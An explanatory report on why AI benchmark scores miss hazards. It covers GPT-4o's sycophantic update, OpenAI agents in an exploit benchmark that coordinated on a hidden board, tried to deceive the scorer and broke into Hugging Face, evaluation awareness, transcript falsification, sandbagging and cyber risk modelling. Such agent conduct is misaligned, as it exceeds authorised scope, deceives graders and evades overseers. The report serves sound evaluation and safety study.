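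Designers mostly test for behaviour they already know about. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote its test of whether models stay within scope, so Astra's perfect result shows improvement on a failure that had already happened. Even known behaviour is hard to count. AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases.

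Using a propensity benchmark in training can also make it less informative. A reward-seeking model may learn only that graders penalise a certain action in one kind of scenario, so its score improves while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. More varied scenarios help against simpler faults, but Højmark and colleagues argue that they may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will score well in every scenario.

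More realistic scenarios would make tests harder for models to recognise, and researchers can also try to suppress recognition inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings to do this, because without it they may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control. Comparing behaviour with and without suppression would show how much recognition changes behaviour and in which direction, information that cheema found missing. However, suppression works only on the signs of recognition that researchers have identified.

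Højmark and colleagues avoided part of the problem by changing models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. When they did state the preferences, some models recognized that they were being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, interpreted the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. An evaluator who counted that answer would have recorded that the model puts users first.

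## Hazards that test results did not show in advance

Developers sometimes fail to test even for behaviour they already know about. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, for some time before April 2025. Sycophancy means trying too hard to please users, for example by agreeing with them when they are wrong, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. In late April the company still released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, after a review in which most measurements looked good.

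### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the failure to relying too heavily on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Three days later, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

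The update added a reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then tested the combined model. Fixed sets of questions measured mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked to the model at length. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Lastly, a small number of ordinary users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related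 problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The fixed tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over a few people's impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

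The user trial was poorly suited to finding this problem. It measured approval through clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just changed the training to put more weight on approval, and someone whose anger a chatbot endorses may well click thumbs-up. Averaging could have hidden the harm even if the people affected had complained. If 98 percent of users rate a new version one point higher and 2 percent rate it 20 points lower, the average rises by about 0.6 points. With 500 million users, that 2 percent would be 10 million people.

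OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear from early use, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A better test could probably have caught the flattery. For example, testers could present the same bad business plan as the user's own and as a stranger's, and check whether the model's verdict changes. Effects that build up over weeks of conversation would be harder to catch, and OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. But OpenAI did not have to wait for a new test before deciding on the release, because the expert testers had already noticed something wrong.

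OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and gave more weight to testers' judgement. It committed to treating personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. The company had expected the April update to be subtle and had not announced it proactively, but it later concluded that no release is small.

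### Agents that pooled their discoveries

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 started with a benchmark called ExploitGym, which contains 898 real software flaws. An agent has to use each flaw to take control of a program and retrieve a flag, and the score is the share of tasks solved. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to find out what its models could do. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

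Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then turned to OpenAI's own research systems, where a security alert exposed them on 19 July.

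Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended, because not every flaw allows an attacker to take control. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack grew out of this search and that its main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The scorer did not in fact check the agents' method, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

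A benchmark score could not have revealed this behaviour. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had solved. An agent scores zero whether it recognises that a task is impossible and stops or breaks into another company's servers. The most dangerous behaviour was concentrated among the tasks that produced zeros, which assessors usually read as a sign of limited ability.

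The successes are hard to interpret too. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI they estimated that 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow an attacker to take control, but OpenAI's models had together produced correct answers for 78 percent of the tasks. That estimate may be too low, but a scorer that doesn't check an agent's method would also count flags the agent obtained without using the flaw to take control.

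Scores for single agents also reveal little about what many agents can do together. Imagine an attack that requires three discoveries in a row, where each agent has an independent 1 percent chance of making any one of them:

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one agent completes the attack |
| --- | --- |
| One agent | 0.0001% |
| 700 isolated agents | 0.07% |
| 700 agents that share every discovery | 99.7% |

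The benchmark score would be practically zero in the first two arrangements and would not predict the result of the third. Sharing progress raises the chance of success far more than adding agents alone, because each agent can start from the furthest point that any of them has reached. The last figure is too high for real agents, since copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. If 700 similar agents were only as effective as 20 independent ones, their chance would fall to 0.6 percent, still about 6,000 times the chance for one agent. An assessor would therefore need to know how much the agents' attempts differ and how well they communicate, and neither appears in an average score.

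Besides sharing discoveries, some of the real agents ran experiments that could ruin their own results but would help the others. Wijk and colleagues found that this helped the group reach milestones that no agent could have reached alone. One agent coordinated much of the work and handed out hundreds of assignments.

Agents also affected one another's willingness to act. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued. Other agents refused to join the attack, and one agent vetoed another's proposal to email a real person. Measuring the propensities of isolated agents would miss this pressure and restraint.

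After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Such a test would have been useful in June, but its designers would have had to think of combining impossible tasks, very long runs and a hidden channel between agents. They would also have needed somewhere secure to run it, since the attack happened inside an evaluation that OpenAI believed it had isolated.

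OpenAI already had more direct evidence. During a training run on 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant those findings were. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

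The most useful missing information was therefore what the agents were doing, which a harder benchmark would not have shown. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The outside investigation also has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. Evaluators who hope to use transcripts where scores are no longer informative therefore risk relying on evidence that a model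 has altered.

### How incidents changed Anthropic's risk rating

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a faulty setup at an outside evaluator had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July. Five days later, AISI reported the unsanctioned actions that Mythos 5 had taken on the live internet, in a test where the model was meant to have internet access.

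On 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links the change mainly to the AISI test, so the attack on Hugging Face probably mattered more as the reason Anthropic searched its records than as evidence about Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main arguments still supported "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

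In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January 2026, and nobody at the company had noticed by the time Anthropic rated the risk very low in February. Anthropic could have made that assessment more accurate without running new tests, by examining the records of old ones.

Anthropic changed another rating in the same report for a reason no model evaluation could have revealed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. After discovering the gap, Anthropic raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A test of the filters could have missed the gap if they worked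 perfectly whenever they were on.

### A jump that specialised tests did show

The test results gave much clearer warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The upward bend in Anthropic's internal capability index was a reason to look more closely. But the index is a general score, so identifying hacking as the main concern required the company's cyber tests, some of which worked much better than others.

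Cybench was no longer useful because Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the puzzles Anthropic ran from it, in all ten attempts at each. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw in real software from a description. The score there rose from 67 percent for Opus 4.6 to 83 percent for Mythos Preview. Someone who saw only these two results might have expected a moderate improvement.

In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later test, Mythos Preview did so very reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Almost all of its successes relied on the same two flaws, but it still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those flaws and tested again. In total, Mythos Preview could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably.

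AISI also found a large change on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. According to AppSec Adventures' summary of the results, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The six-step gain in the average understates this change, because an attacker who wants to take over a network gets much more from a model that sometimes finishes. A month later, Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

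On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. But some observers had concluded that the two models were about equally good at hacking, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5 and because many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were nearly saturated. The later benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym separated the models clearly. Epoch AI published its index in June, so it could measure the jump in hacking ability better than an index of the public benchmarks available in April.

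The index mostly measures how well models exploit known flaws, and much less how well they find new ones, because Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding them. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142 percent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level and 262 percent more in May, which suggests a big effect. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. The startup AISLE said that even small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

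Evaluators could settle much of this by giving an older model and a newer one the same code and budget, then counting the real flaws and false alarms from each. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. That would still matter, because people have to check each reported flaw.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to selected partners who maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. It did this mainly because, in work with real software, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. Under that policy, it had assessed the risks from misaligned models, automated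 research, and chemical and biological weapons, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

Testing had revealed the hazard, but Anthropic's framework did not require the company to act on it. OpenAI's framework has capability thresholds for cybersecurity, so a similar result at OpenAI would have called for specific safeguards. Mowshowitz considers it odd that Anthropic still left cyberattacks out of its main threat models in August. He understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. When withholding a model is voluntary, a developer can still choose to release the next one, even if benchmarks improve.

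### Why known failures do not give a failure rate

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The version it did release was considerably better at exploiting flaws than GPT-5.5, which weakens the argument of sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 had become widely available without a cyber catastrophe. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. When a developer acts on a warning and prevents harm, no incident occurs, so critics can always argue that the warning was unnecessary.

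This makes it hard to judge tests by their known failures. The following invented example has 100 hazards in new models, and the tests are good in one case and poor in the other:

| Outcome | Good tests | Poor tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caught before release | 80 | 20 |
| Missed, and later became publicly known | 5 | 5 |
| Missed, and nobody noticed | 15 | 75 |
| Share of hazards missed | 20% | 80% |

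If developers fix the failures they catch without disclosing them, the public sees five failures in both cases. Mythos Preview is an exception because Anthropic, for the first time, published a system card for a model it wasn't releasing generally. Developers usually have less reason to publicise a flaw they found and removed during training.

Tests can also overstate a danger, but those cases attract less attention than a break-in, so a collection of famous surprises would leave them out. For example, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices from models with access to expert-level knowledge.

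Even when the number of trials is known, it may be too small to estimate a failure rate usefully. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before it explained the sycophancy problem. If exactly one of the five was seriously flawed, and the updates were comparable, the underlying rate of serious flaws could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 70 percent.

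Anthropic searched far more transcripts than AISI had test runs, but its count of failures is less reliable. Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly 1 in 47,000. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, a rate almost 4,000 times as high. The two rates cover different models and tasks, and AISI counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic looked for break-ins. AISI reported both the failures and the number of runs, so its rate is usable for its own tests, though not for ordinary work.

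The chance of discovery also varies with the kind of harm. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o had become too agreeable, and Hugging Face detected its intruders and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A model that gave slightly worse advice to people in distress could go unnoticed for months, because each conversation would look normal.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Companies would also have to record how many runs they examined and how they searched them to calculate incident rates from these logs. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it left out a set of transcripts, and the company noticed the omission only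 while gathering records to share with METR.

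## Turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm

Good incident records could eventually show how often AI models cause harm, but a developer has to decide whether to release a new model before it has any record. The developer can estimate the harm in advance with a risk model, which is an explicit chain of steps from an AI model's ability to a harm, with an estimate for each step.

An assessor who builds a risk model for misuse first chooses a scenario with a kind of attacker, a target and a method. The assessor then divides the scenario into quantities to estimate, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each stage of an attack and the loss from a successful attack. Records of past attacks help to set the values for a world without AI. Experts then judge how each value would change if the attackers had an AI model with a given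 benchmark result. Combining the values, along with the experts' uncertainty about them, gives one range for yearly harm with AI and another without it.

This calculation uses the score at only one point. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes benchmarks as most useful for showing whether a capability exists, not how likely its use would be or how serious the consequences. The experts have to estimate both from the capability.

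### Linking Cybench to one step of an attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (March 2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to link benchmark scores to risk for one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The group gets in, installs malware, spreads through the network, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The study covered only the malware step. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that a group without AI has a 25 percent chance of succeeding at this step.

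Cybench suited the purpose because it records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough order of difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles. For each one, they asked the experts to suppose that it was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate how likely a group using that model would be to succeed with its malware. The experts were to assume that safeguards didn't hinder the group.

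Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered throughout the two-hour online workshop. They worked in two separate groups. For each puzzle they had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The researchers later excluded answers from two experts who had misunderstood the question, so the published estimates for the three hardest puzzles come from five people. These are the revised estimates:

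| Hardest puzzle the AI model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 percent to 30–35 percent, and that a model able to saturate Cybench would raise it to 40–65 percent.

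Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves such puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy, because real malware involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Within each group, the final estimates for the hardest puzzle were almost identical, but the members had discussed it only with one another. One Group B expert said the discussion had shifted attention from how hard the puzzle was to how closely it resembled a real network. The five estimates are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five, and grouping the experts differently might have changed the average.

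The mapping was useful for about a year. In early 2025 the best models reliably solved puzzles that took the fastest human team up to about half an hour. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89 percent of the Cybench puzzles Anthropic ran, and that both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all of them. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 no longer lists Cybench among the cyber capability tests.

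The mapping now gives Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same value, although only Mythos Preview could reliably turn Firefox flaws into attacks. The value also no longer answers the question the experts considered, which was about a model that could solve nothing harder than the puzzle in front of them. For a model that can do much more, 40 to 65 percent is at best a lower bound. (It could also be too high, if the model learned the solutions in training.)

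Harder tests exist. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) mentions one that Irregular released in late June, which covers tasks such as gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network. But experts would have to make new estimates for each new test.

### A method for whole scenarios

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) extended the approach from one step to a whole scenario. Each quantity has its own indicator, usually the benchmark whose tasks most resemble that part of the attack. The benchmark must be unsaturated and widely accepted, and the assessors must be able to rank its tasks by difficulty.

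They then choose about five tasks that range from easy to hard, and each task defines a capability level. An AI model at a given level solves that level's task more than nine times in ten, solves the easier ones too, and mostly fails at anything harder. The experts estimate the quantity at every level, so an assessor can later use a new AI model's benchmark results to look up its values without calling the experts back.

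The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group, then revise them privately. The assessors combine the revised estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. For every value, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. Letting experts state that confidence themselves is meant to reduce overconfidence. The procedure can take up to a month of part-time work for one scenario.

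A computer then fits a probability distribution to each answer. It draws a random value from every distribution, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this many times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. If an attack needs several stages, the program multiplies their chances of success. If an attack can succeed by either of two independent routes, with chances a and b, the program uses 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For example, an attacker with a 10 percent chance through phishing and a 20 percent chance through a software flaw gets in 28 percent of the time.

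Simply multiplying the best guesses would usually give too low an answer. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the method uses a distribution with lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b, whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

If the best guess is 10 attacking groups but the number could be anywhere from 5 to 75, the mean is 20, twice the best guess.

The program also takes all the values in one draw from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of three quantities and another thinks it changes none of them. The first expects eight times the harm and the second expects no change, so the average is 4.5 times. If the program mixed their answers at random, the average would be only about 3.4 times, and the eightfold increase would appear in an eighth of the draws instead of half.

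### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The indicators were Cybench and BountyBench, the latter a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers compared a world without AI to two others. In one, attackers had the best models of late 2025, which solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. In the other, attackers had a model that saturated both benchmarks.

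The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

With the AI models of the time, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in amateur phishing. They were higher still with a model that saturated both benchmarks. AI didn't consistently favour weak or strong attackers, and no single quantity drove the increase across scenarios. Ransomware groups that attack small companies carried out many more successful attacks, while those that attack large companies carried out only a few more.

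In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. Claude attributed this to current tools, which it said would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the apparent reduction is an artefact of Claude's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those estimated for the world without AI. This lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For example, a best guess of 10 groups gives a mean of about 20 with a range of 5 to 75, but about 10 with a range of 8 to 14.

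In the one scenario with human estimates, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times Claude's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful. Those comparisons can also mislead, because an estimator that is too low on quantities but not on probabilities will underestimate the risk in scenarios where AI mainly lets criminals attack more often.

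### The same gain in score, two different losses

The basic calculation is simple:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

In this invented example, the best available AI model improves from 20 to 60 percent on a hacking benchmark. The table shows how that improvement affects attacks against small firms and against large, well-defended ones.

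| | Small firms, before | Small firms, after | Large firms, before | Large firms, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacking groups | 100 | 150 | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $60 million | $20 million | $24 million |

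Expected losses from attacks on small firms and large firms start out equal, but the same 40-point benchmark gain adds $40 million to losses at small firms and $4 million at large ones. Attackers of small firms were short of time and skilled people, and the AI model makes up for both. Attackers of a large firm have a 50 percent chance of getting in, a 25 percent chance of making the malware work and a 20 percent chance of reaching the valuable data unnoticed. The AI model raises only the chance of making the malware work, from 25 to 30 percent.

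A further gain could reverse the order. If the next AI model learned to avoid detection and raised the chance of success at the last stage from 20 to 80 percent, the expected loss for large firms would jump to $96 million. Claude's explanations in the nine scenarios often mentioned bottlenecks like this, which hold attackers back until an AI model gets past them. As scores rise, harm can therefore stay almost flat for a long time and then increase steeply.

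Harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the harm with AI by a factor that is 1 for a model the public can use through the company's servers, less than 1 for restricted access and possibly more than 1 for published weights. The paper's values for this factor, like most of its other inputs, are illustrative guesses.

### How far to trust the estimates

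Nobody knows how accurate the experts' estimates are. In the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, as they arguably should if they know their peers disagree. The correlation between the two was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. One expert estimated a quantity with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently by overlooking the starting figure. Agreement among the experts wouldn't show that their estimates were accurate, because no data yet link benchmark scores to attackers' real success.

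In an earlier, more encouraging check, the researchers sent one reviewer 12 probabilities for a world without AI, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can recognise a wrong figure about familiar attacks, which is easier than predicting what a new AI model will change.

The starting figures are uncertain too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* puts the yearly worldwide damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. The two figures measure different things, but an AI model that increased cybercrime by 1 percent would add $5 billion a year based on the first figure and $166 million based on the second.

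A risk model can also leave out the hazard that matters most. The December method starts from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and narrows them down partly by what has happened before. Murray and colleagues defended this by arguing that new kinds of attack would probably make up a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of the nine scenarios could have included that attack, since each begins with people who decide to commit a crime. A new attack is hard to include even when someone foresees it, because if nobody attempts it today, the starting number of attackers is zero and stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

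Here too, one score has to stand for many abilities. Amateur phishing, the scenario with the largest increase, depends on deceiving people, which neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests. The estimators had to guess how persuasive an AI model would be from how well it hacks. Using several benchmarks for each quantity would help, but it would require many more estimates. Two benchmarks with five levels each give 25 combinations, so the ransomware scenario would need 250 estimates instead of 50.

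Errors shared across scenarios are harder to spot. If testers elicit too little of an AI model's ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every scenario that uses the result will understate the risk. The experts' ranges don't include this possibility because the experts take the capability level as given.

These weaknesses support the argument for capability thresholds, although thresholds also rest on assumptions about risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single figure can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than it is. A published risk model at least lets critics identify and replace the assumption that produced the figure.

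It is also much easier to show that a number is wrong than a phrase like "significantly higher risk". If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly totals stay flat, its makers have to find the mistake. In one of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues predict a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI models saturate BountyBench, and they expect it to be large enough for security companies to notice. A clean test will be difficult because AI models, criminals' habits and defences all change at the same time. The researchers therefore also want to publish predictions before uplift studies begin and compare them with the results.

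For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found the evidence too limited to support any numerical estimate, and used the exercise to identify which measurements were missing. Where estimates exist, a risk model can show which disagreement is worth resolving first. If attackers of the large firms in the invented example had an AI model that could solve Frog WAF, the yearly loss would be about $30 million using Group B's estimate for the malware step and about $57 million using Group A's average. An uplift study of that step could show which group was closer.

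## Evidence to report beside an aggregate score

Even when nobody can yet estimate harm with confidence, as with biological weapons, a developer can publish information that an aggregate score leaves out. Some proposals add detail about a model's abilities or the tests themselves. Others add evidence from transcripts, real use and inside the company. All of them take more resources to produce than a single number, and there is little direct evidence so far that they lead to better release decisions.

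### Ability profiles

An average doesn't show which abilities a task requires or which of them a model lacks. ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels") provides this information by describing tasks and models on the same 18 dimensions (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*). Eleven are general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how much work it contains, which also make it harder. A language model follows a written rubric for each dimension to rate how much a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way.

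The model under test then answers the questions. Its ability in a dimension is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. The success rate at each level counts only questions whose demands in every other dimension are no higher than that level. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change the result. The ADeLe Team contrasts this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a model's value depends on which other models and benchmarks are included in the fit.

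Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in natural science, and a chemistry question demands level 1 in reasoning and level 4 in science. The model will probably fail for lack of knowledge. Someone comparing averages would predict success, since the model's mean ability is 3 and the question's mean demand is 2.5.

Zhou and colleagues tested such predictions by training a simple statistical program for each of 15 language models. The program used a question's ratings, including one for how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the program gives a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A perfect program scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A benchmark average also scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same estimate.

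| Questions to predict | ADeLe, all 15 models | Fine-tuned language model, all 15 models | ADeLe, OpenAI's o1 only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The rival method, a language model trained on the text of the questions, took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the ADeLe program took four seconds. On entirely new benchmarks ADeLe did better on average, but for o1, the most accurate model in the study, the two methods were almost equal (0.71 and 0.70). That near-equal result matters for risk assessment, which is mostly about strong models and unfamiliar tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88 percent, but that figure appears to be the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar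 tasks, not the share of correct predictions.

The ratings can also show that a benchmark tests the wrong thing. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks measure with those their designers claim to measure. The best match was 40 percent, and nine of the benchmarks scored zero.

Most of the work is in running the model on all the questions, which can take thousands of hours of processor time for a large model. A shorter set of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same profiles. Evaluators can rate a new benchmark in hours or days. But the first version of ADeLe has few very hard questions and no tasks that require an agent to act over many steps. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since. In principle, an assessor could rate each stage of a network break-in and find the one where a model would fail, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.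 They warn that a dishonest developer could use the public rubrics to choose which questions its model should fail, and so produce a believable profile of a weaker model.

An ability profile still leaves out propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the method to tendencies, where both too much and too little can cause failure. A model that is too cautious turns down a good bet, and a reckless one accepts a bad bet. If a task has an acceptable range from l to u, the chance that a model with tendency θ succeeds is proportional to

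σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

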